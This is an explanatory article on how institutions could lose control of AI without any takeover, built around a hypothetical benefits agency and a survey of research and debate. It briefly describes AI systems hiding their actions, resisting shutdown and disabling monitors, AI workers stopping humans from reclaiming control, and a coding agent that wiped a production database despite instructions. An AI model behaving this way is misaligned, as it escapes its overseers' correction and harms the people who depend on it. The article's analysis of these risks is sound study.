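# Loss of human control over AI systems inside institutions that cannot test them

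## What it means to lose control without a takeover

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome that governments, AI companies and researchers now try to assess and prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most writing on the subject concerns a takeover, in which a highly capable system works against the people who run it, hides what it is doing and resists shutdown.

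Some researchers think people could lose control of AI without any system seizing it. In this scenario, ministries, banks and hospitals adopt AI because it is cheaper or faster than staff, or because their competitors have it, but they cannot adequately test or understand it. They check its output less closely over time, while the employees who used to do the work leave or lose the skill through lack of practice (deskilling). Eventually the institution cannot tell whether the system is doing its job, and could not manage without it even if it were failing. How likely this is and how far it could go are disputed.

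In a hypothetical case, a national benefits agency receives a million claims a year. Caseworkers have always decided them using application forms, payslips and medical letters. To save money, the agency buys a model that a software company has trained on several years of old claims and the caseworkers' decisions. For each new claim, the model returns "approve" or "refuse". Twenty caseworkers stay on to review its decisions and correct mistakes. This is called human oversight, an arrangement in which a person is meant to review, correct or stop a system's decisions. Nobody at the agency knows how to build a model or analyze how one works.

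### Learned systems and written rules

The agency could have automated its work in an older way, by having a programmer write the eligibility law into software as a series of conditions: if the household's income is below one figure and its savings are below another, approve the claim. When such a program refuses a claim, somebody can find the line of code responsible, compare it with the law and change it.

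The model the agency bought is a learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. It is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. A training program runs an old claim through the formula, compares the result with the caseworker's decision, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the formula reproduces the old decisions well.

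Engineers can print out all of those numbers and learn little from them. Typically no single parameter stands for income or for disability. Each one affects many outputs in combination with a great many others, so its value means nothing on its own. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it to find out what it will return for a particular claim, but there are far too many possible claims to run them all. A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its workings why it gave an output or what it will do next. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast, describing rule-based systems as more directly interpretable and reliable within the domain of their rules, and trained systems as typically more opaque and less predictable. Developers are in a better position than buyers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even they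 cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in training, or give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will not behave harmfully.

In one small experiment described in that report, researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin always lay in the same spot, and when they moved it, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so nobody could have told from the scores which one the system had learned. Something similar could happen at the agency. Suppose that in the old files most people who applied on paper earned too much to qualify. A model that relied on paper forms instead of income would do well on those files, but would go wrong once a post office campaign brought in paper applications from poor people. A difference between the cases a system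 was trained or tested on and those it handles in use is called a distribution shift. It threatens a test's external validity, the degree to which the result holds outside the test.

### What control consists of

Much of the literature on losing control never defines control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control winning, because they could not have won reliably. Chin and colleagues also distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach it. The benefits agency's goal might be to pay everyone who qualifies, and nobody else, within a month. The system is then everything it uses to do this, including the model, the reviewers, the payment software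 and the appeals office.

They also express the idea as a function. For a goal *g* and a system *s*, *f(g, s)* is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has at least one system available for which *f(g, s)* is "yes". An entity can therefore be in control of some goals and not others. With the same model, the agency may be in control of how fast it pays but not of whether it pays the right people.

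Four things have to be in place, and each can fail.

The entity must be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI system and later wants it to do something different, but finds that replacing it is too expensive or practically impossible. For example, if parliament widens eligibility in April and the supplier needs until December to retrain the model, the agency applies the old eligibility rules for eight months.

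It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, an idea from control theory. Sensing fails when information is missing or skewed, as when a bus company plans its routes from data on users of its app and so overlooks the elderly. The agency has the same problem if it learns of wrongful refusals only through appeals, since many people who are refused never appeal. Decisions can be bad even when the information is good. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that cold posed to its rubber seals, but managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. A correct decision can also fail if the action comes too late, as when a patient gets the right antibiotic after an infection has spread.

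Control also requires capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A system must have enough responses, and strong and quick enough ones, to deal with what happens around it. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues add that what a system will do in practice matters more than what it could do, so a powerful heater that its owner has capped to save fuel fails in the same blizzard. At the agency, twenty reviewers who each read 25 files a day for 220 days get through 110,000 files a year, or about one claim in nine. If managers tell the reviewers to open only the files that the model marks as doubtful, the reviewers will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

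Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. Chin and colleagues cite the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff were rewarded for the number of extra accounts customers opened and were later accused of creating fake ones. The agency might pay its supplier for every claim settled without human help and judge its reviewers by files closed per day. The supplier and reviewers could then all meet their targets while the agency missed its own. Closer supervision can help, but rules that keep the parts in line also limit what they can do when something unexpected happens.

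On this account, people lose control whenever an AI system disrupts what they were trying to do, even if the system gains no control itself. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control more narrowly, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. An agency with a working off switch but no idea when to use it might seem to have control under the narrower definition, but it plainly lacks control under the wider one. A drawback of the wider definition is that it makes even a broken thermostat a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses in their sense have existed for a long time. Many stay small, but some exceed what can be contained. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. How alarming a loss of control is therefore depends on how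 far up the hierarchy of goals it reaches and whether anyone can recover from it.

### Passive and active loss of control

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They do this either because someone designed or instructed them to, or because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. People may also stop overseeing systems they could still check, because they trust them and nobody requires the checks. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more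 than they would otherwise choose. Proponents of the concept of gradual disempowerment use the term for the extreme form of passive loss of control, in which humans permanently lose influence over economies, states and culture.

Active and passive loss of control can occur together, since a system that works against its overseers can do so more easily when they have stopped checking it. But passive loss of control does not depend on misalignment. The agency can lose control over who gets paid even if its model has no real goal beyond matching old decisions.

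Researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than active loss of control. The 2025 edition noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study". A footnote in the 2026 edition limits the section on loss of control to the active kind and refers readers to a section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios. There the panel describes as highly speculative the idea that many small losses of individual autonomy might add up to a wider social effect, and notes that methods for measuring such an effect are lacking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both kinds in its definition, but the assessment it recommends is mostly about the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the distinction but covers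 only active, unintended cases. One reason for the imbalance is that passive loss of control is harder to test. A laboratory can put a model in a test environment and see whether it disables a monitor, but it cannot do the same with a ministry over fifteen years. The shortage of evidence on passive loss of control is therefore only weak evidence about whether the risk is high or low.

The idea goes back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, disputed the common belief that people can always intervene in a machine they made. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task. He pointed to draughts-playing programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to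 20 hours of play. When a machine works faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot sense their body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, control fails there at sensing, even though nothing in the factory resists the owner.

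Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, wanted to keep computers away from decisions such as law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he objected especially because large AI programs are "incomprehensible", according to the University of St Andrews lecture notes *What computers shouldn't do*. The notes use the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how the machine works and still not know why it made a particular move. Weizenbaum also wrote about dependence. In a passage Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he says that a computer becomes "an indispensable component of any structure" once people have integrated it thoroughly enough. Weizenbaum was writing mainly about programs that people had coded by hand, so opacity did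 not begin with machine learning. But a patient reader can in principle trace a hand-written program back to instructions somebody wrote, and would find only arithmetic in a learned one.

Neither man said much about why the people in charge would stop checking. Psychologists who study automation have since described two habits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a caseworker confirms a system's refusal despite having the payslip that proves the claimant eligible. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less because it has usually worked, as when the caseworker no longer opens the file.

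### Degrees of severity

A wrongly refused claim and the end of human self-government are very different events, and talk of "losing control" can blur them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to separate the degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees:

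- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They also mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, which is a deviation because regaining control was simple. The 2026 international definition requires recovery to be "extremely costly or impossible", so it starts somewhere in the bounded range.

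If the benefits agency's model wrongly refuses 3% of claims and each of the 30,000 people affected loses $4,000, the damage is $120 million a year. That is a deviation on this scale, however serious it is for the people concerned. If nobody notices the error, the total passes $1.4 billion in the twelfth year. If twelve such agencies have bought the same model and it makes the same mistake in all of them in a correlated failure, the total passes the line within a single year.

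The scale is poorly suited to slow cases like this. Stix and colleagues used one economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a harm that is modest each year but very hard to stop. The least costly of their 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so none falls near the lower threshold. They also excluded human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain.

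## The argument that ordinary adoption can end human control

Nobody has yet seen a society lose control of AI through delegation alone. The case for worrying about it rests on an argument about how institutions behave, which several researchers have made in different forms. Combined, their versions have six premises:

1. Institutions adopt learned systems because the systems are cheaper than people, or do better on the measures that managers can see.
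2. The institutions cannot verify how the systems will behave in rare or new cases.
3. People check the systems less as they come to trust them.
4. Human skill and other ways of doing the work disappear.
5. Errors, or goals that nobody intended, then persist and spread.
6. Eventually, correcting them costs more than anyone can pay.

If this happens in enough important institutions, the result is passive loss of control. It can happen without anyone being foolish. A manager buys the cheaper system to meet a budget, and a reviewer stops opening files after finding nothing wrong in the last thousand.

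### The six premises at the benefits agency

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency can decide ten claims a day and works 220 days a year. Deciding a million claims a year then takes about 455 caseworkers, who cost $27.3 million at $60,000 each. The supplier charges $5 million a year for the model and the 20 reviewers cost $1.2 million, so the agency saves about $21 million a year. At the error rate assumed earlier, wrongful refusals cost claimants $120 million a year. Caseworkers made mistakes too, so some of that loss predates the model, but only the saving appears in the agency's accounts.

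Before signing the contract, the agency tests the model on 10,000 old claims and finds that it agrees with the caseworkers on 97% of them. Few of the old claims came from poor people who applied on paper, and the test happens to include five. If the model got all five wrong, its score would fall by 0.05 percentage points. Then the post office runs its campaign, and thousands of such people apply.

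In the first year the reviewers read their files carefully. They agree with the model nearly every time, so by the fourth year they confirm most refusals from a summary screen. By the tenth year most of the old caseworkers have retired. Suppose the 20 reviewers can still decide a claim from scratch, and each can train three newcomers a year, who can then do the same. The agency would have 80 caseworkers after one year, 320 after two, and 455 during the third. But if the reviewers have only ever confirmed the model's answers, nobody is left to train newcomers.

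The supplier retrains the model every year on the agency's latest decisions, most of which the model made itself. Its refusals of poor people who applied on paper go into the training data as correct answers. Agencies in neighbouring countries notice the savings and buy the same model.

An auditor eventually finds the error. Switching the model off would delay payments for two years or more, including those to the several hundred thousand people whose claims it handles correctly, so a minister might reasonably leave it running. Stopping the model has become more disruptive over those ten years, even if its error rate has not risen.

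Even so, the agency can recover. Parliament could pay every claimant provisionally while programmers write the eligibility law into conventional software. The six premises are not enough to show that a failure like this would lead to a loss of control that humanity could never reverse, and the main versions of the argument add different premises to reach that conclusion.

### The pull of visible measures

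In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why visible measures become more dangerous as systems improve. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether voting for that candidate would help create the kind of society the voter wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their actual control over resources. Institutions already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measure.

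Institutions therefore choose proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to improve it is to improve the real thing. Suppose the benefits agency pays its supplier a bonus when fewer refused claimants appeal. The supplier can earn the bonus by making fewer mistakes, or by using a model that concentrates refusals on people who never appeal, such as those who read the language poorly. Training that rewards fewer appeals rewards both equally. Christiano expects the same to happen on a larger scale, with police forces that end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints because both improve the public's reported sense of security.

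He thinks people will notice such problems for a while and choose better proxies. As the economy grows more complex, choosing them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the task to more AI systems, which again pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People will in fact be getting richer for some time, and well-informed observers will disagree about whether the new arrangement is worse than corporate lobbying or ordinary corruption.

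Christiano's version of the argument describes what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In comments under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The second half of the essay, about systems that seek influence for themselves, concerns active loss of control.

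### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

The argument consists of six claims. Economies, states and cultures currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, although nothing guarantees this. They do so because people deliberately act to keep them that way and because they rely on human work and thought. If institutions come to rely on people less, both of these influences weaken. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Since institutions influence one another, problems in one can make the others worse. If they all move away from what people want, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to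 feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, to mean how well an institution serves what people want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people in order to function. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders, so even an autocrat has some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. The government also depends on soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

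The benefits agency had this kind of implicit alignment without planning it. Its 455 caseworkers could strike, tell a newspaper about a cruel rule, or interpret the rule generously. Twenty reviewers have much less leverage, and the model will apply whatever it has learned.

The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country whose government relies on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, and citizens take less part in politics. The comparison supports the direction of the claim but is weak evidence for its extreme form, because oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

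They also describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which a skill could disappear before any machine has replaced it. A student who expects AI to do most accounting in ten years has little reason to train as an accountant, and an accounting firm has little reason to pay for the training. With fewer accountants, automation then becomes more necessary.

People could lose control and still live comfortably. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or government payments while machines make a growing share of the decisions. Output rises and most familiar statistics look good. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment might give little warning that absolute disempowerment is coming.

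*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the assistants change what their users write and decide, and the teams still win because they are faster, economically and culturally important work could move away from human values even though a person approves all of it.

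### Dependence that feeds itself

Kulveit and colleagues mainly discuss what people lose once institutions stop needing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, concentrates on why the institutions could not go back to relying on people.

In this argument, ordinary adoption creates a "self-reinforcing dependence". AI systems begin with emails and administrative work, move on to running projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Each step speeds up business, so companies need more AI to keep pace. An importer whose rivals change their prices every minute must either have an employee approve each price and lose customers, or let the AI set prices without approval.

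Hendrycks and colleagues call the next stage "irreversible entanglement". Markets and essential infrastructure rely on AI so heavily that removing it could make them collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. Governments can't safely remove AI from their armed forces either, because an army without it would lose to one that had it. They compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

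This part of the paper is only four paragraphs long and contains no data, so much of its argument rests on the comparison with the electricity grid. That comparison also shows that dependence alone does not end control. Modern societies depend completely on electricity, yet engineers control the grid in any normal sense. They know how its parts work and can isolate a failing section, and hospitals have generators. When shutting a system down would be very disruptive, people lose control of it only if nobody can diagnose or replace it. The argument therefore depends on its premises about verification and lost skill at least as much as on dependence itself.

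*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives a plausible account of how organisations lose the skills needed to control AI. When an organisation replaces workers with AI, it sees the savings immediately but doesn't notice the decline in its ability to maintain and govern the system. Much of this decline comes from cuts to recruitment. A firm that stops hiring junior programmers saves money this year, but in ten years it will have fewer senior programmers who can tell whether the AI's code is sound.

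### Observations and forecasts

Researchers can investigate much of the argument now. They can find out why a hospital bought a system and what tests the hospital ran first. They can give reviewers work that contains known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, or ask former caseworkers to decide claims by hand. Records of older automated systems show how long errors lasted before somebody corrected them.

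In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare military AI with nuclear weapons. Under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so they used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do, has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. A benefits agency needs less proof than an arms treaty requires, but it also has far less expertise than a defence ministry.

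Even where observation supports a premise, the size of the effect matters. Reviewers who once opened every file might end up opening half, which could be plenty to expose a common error. The argument holds only if checking falls too low to expose errors and people lose skills faster than they could relearn them.

Other parts of the argument are forecasts. Studies of present-day agencies cannot establish that the same habits will spread to nearly all important institutions, or that correction will one day become infeasible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would give earlier warning, including AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They concede that many institutions have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

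### From many failures to a permanent loss

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from failures in many institutions to an irreversible loss of control for humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not cause such a loss. People would have to transfer important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful influence as a result, and then lose every realistic way of restoring it. Each transition needs its own evidence. A society could delegate a great deal and still keep the right to overrule its AI systems, something to replace them with, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

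In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to fill the gap with systems analysis, the study of how disturbances travel between connected parts. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with a "decisive" event such as a takeover.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which several problems that might each have been survivable alone occur together. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices have given criminals a way into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and governments busy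 with their own emergencies cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends differently from the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where society may go on running smoothly without human influence. It also requires an attacker, because adoption only makes society fragile. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example shows that a shock can spread fast, but not that societies fail to recover from one.

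*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Traders had spent years moving to automated systems when a single large sell order set off a chain of selling by fast algorithms that erased almost $1 trillion in market value. The crash supports the idea that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but it is a limited precedent because prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

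For the loss to be permanent, something has to stop people from repairing the damage. The argument relies on competition, the interdependence of institutions and much more capable AI to do this.

#### Competition

Competition would explain why people who see the danger do not stop adopting AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that do not. Christiano expects that some states may "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about markets and armies.

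This assumption is persuasive for a trading firm, but less so for a benefits agency. Claimants cannot go to another agency, and keeping human caseworkers does not put a country at a military disadvantage. The pressure on the agency comes from its budget, which parliament can change. Within a country, the law can also impose the same oversight on every company, so that none gains by dropping it. The assumption is strongest between rival states, which have no common authority and, as Fujimoto and Benz stress, cannot easily verify what each other's systems do.

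#### Interdependence

Interdependence would explain why healthy institutions do not rescue failing ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in either direction. Governments can restrain companies and voters can restrain governments, but companies can also influence both, as tobacco companies did when they spent money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that solving a problem in one institution can move it to another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people have an income again. But they now depend on the state's payments while the state no longer needs their taxes, which gives it more leverage over them.

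In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain unions, protest movements, rival elites and people who refuse to use things they dislike. He argues that such conflict would make the future much less predictable than a steady decline, though he does not promise that it would end well.

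If imitation and competition increased the number of uncorrected failures by 20% a year, and auditors, courts, journalists and voters corrected a quarter of them each year, the total would shrink by 10% a year, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. If they corrected only a tenth, it would grow by 8% a year and double in nine years. Under the same pressure to adopt, failures can therefore grow or shrink depending on the rate of correction, which nobody has measured. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related quantity, the gap *G(t) = C*<sub>AI</sub>*(t) − C*<sub>control</sub>*(t)* between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They warn that neither term has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate.

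Jedlička's charge is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist at some length. But they give reasons why resistance could fail without showing that it would.

#### Much more capable systems

The argument also depends on AI being able to do almost everything people do. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss of influence would come mainly from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". Today, institutions still need people, who can withhold their labour. Christiano's version depends even more on capability. In his comments, he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, so the drift he described might be quite brief. Researchers who expect slow adoption doubt that events would move nearly this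 fast.

Greater capability could also make repair easier. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano in the same discussion, thought the intermediate stages of losing control would not last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase people's effective control, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

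At the benefits agency, a newer model might reread ten years of refusals, compare each one with the law and find the paper applicants in an afternoon. That would solve the problem if somebody could confirm that the newer model was right. Otherwise, the agency would have replaced one system it cannot verify with another. How much a better model helps therefore depends on whether people also get better at testing it.

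On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people who had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers could not take it back. They would have no other options, and the AI workers, by then collectively much more powerful than humans, could stop them. The second reason describes active loss of control, so a purely passive version of the argument can use only the first. But people can usually create new options if they have enough time and money. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people might have neither, because they would have lost their wages and governments would no longer depend on them. That reply already assumes, however, that machines have replaced nearly all human work.

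## The argument that institutions will keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people and organisations will stay in control of it. They doubt two assumptions behind the case for gradual loss of control: that institutions will hand important decisions to systems they cannot verify, and that mistakes will spread faster than anyone corrects them.

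"AI as Normal Technology" puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper accepts that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. But it argues that capability threatens human control only when it turns into power, the ability to change one's environment, and that institutions can limit how much power AI systems get. The paper presents this as a median forecast and attaches no probability to it.

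### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often group together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

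The benefits agency's supplier innovates when it turns a new method into a product for deciding claims, and the agency adopts the product when it signs the contract. Diffusion includes other agencies adopting the product and rewriting the job descriptions, appeal procedures and legislation that have to change before it is much use to them.

A better model does little to speed up the rewriting. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Products can also be slow to develop. Driverless cars improve through practice, but they took over two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each step. AlphaZero, a program that practiced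 chess by playing against itself, learned the game in a few hours.

Slow diffusion would give people time to correct mistakes. If the supplier's model takes 30 years to spread from one country to the next, an error that an auditor finds in the tenth year will have reached a few agencies instead of dozens.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, accepts much of this but denies that it settles the matter. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about the technology. It also disputes the comparison with electricity and personal computers, and suggests comparing AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. An agency that loses its last competent caseworker after 20 years still has none left, so a slow pace helps only if somebody uses the time to respond.

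### Filters against unreliable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. In earlier work with colleagues, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of the systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, with a few hand-picked factors and a formula that people could read, and none used the newest methods. One major reason for this, they argue, is that nobody can anticipate in testing every condition a complicated model will meet.

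Their main example of what can go wrong is a tool from the health software company Epic, which predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool had in effect learned to predict sepsis from its treatment, and that information was missing when hospitals needed a warning, before treatment began.

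The example supports their point about testing, but it fits the prediction poorly. The 2021 study that exposed the failure described the tool as already "widely implemented", so hospitals had discovered the problem after adopting the tool. The list of 50 applications is also mixed evidence, because institutions had held back from opaque models but had still automated many consequential decisions.

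Several filters are supposed to stop unreliable systems, starting with trials in less important settings. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. Regulation is another filter, and examples include the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Customers and courts also punish companies whose products hurt people. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo had a cautious reputation and the best safety record, and it took the lead. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though a handful of companies is a small sample, and they concede that Tesla's approach had not yet done it much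 harm.

Insurers can also screen AI uses by refusing to cover risks they cannot assess. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) reports such a retreat and regards it as a problem to fix. The retreat suggests that liability can slow adoption. But if insurers refused to cover every AI user, careful adopters would gain nothing by being careful.

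Narayanan and Kapoor identify the main weakness of the filters, which is that some harms are hard to trace to a product. When a driverless car hits someone, everybody knows which company to blame. But when a social media feed harms its users, researchers argue for years about whether the feed was responsible, and neither markets nor regulators have dealt with the problem well. The benefits agency looks more like the social media case, since each claimant sees only one decision. Public bodies also sometimes skip the trial stage. The essay cites a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently because the city had not tested it adequately.

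Competition could weaken the filters further. Narayanan and Kapoor write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. They argue that such races stop once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They see no straightforward reason for a similar race between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe systems mostly hurts itself. Nuclear weapons led to an arms race, but many countries saw a public backlash against nuclear power. This argument is good where the worst outcome is an accident at home, but a government at war may prefer a badly tested system to defeat. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces were using it in combat by 2026.

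### Controls outside the model

Much research on AI safety tries to align the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has a limited role. They are equally sceptical of having a person approve every decision, because the person either turns into a rubber stamp or makes the system too slow to compete. On this they agree with the people who worry about gradual loss of control. They differ in thinking that plenty of other methods remain, most of them borrowed from engineering and computer security:

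- Audits, before deployment or at intervals, check how well a system meets its stated goals, and monitoring alerts people when its behaviour departs from what they expect.
- A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops it when some measure crosses a limit, as stock exchanges now do after the flash crash of 2010.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system has access only to the data and tools its task requires.
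- Designers can make actions reversible, or have the system pass uncertain cases to a person.
- Simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

None of these requires anyone to understand the model's parameters. Suppose that of the 30,000 people the agency's model wrongly refuses each year, 10,000 are poor people who applied on paper. A random sample of 2,000 of the year's million claims would contain about 60 wrongful refusals, and about 20 of those would be paper applications. One caseworker deciding ten claims a day could redo the whole sample from scratch in 200 working days. The agency could therefore find the error, which went unnoticed for ten years, within a year and for one salary. It could then set the software to send every refusal of a paper application to a person.

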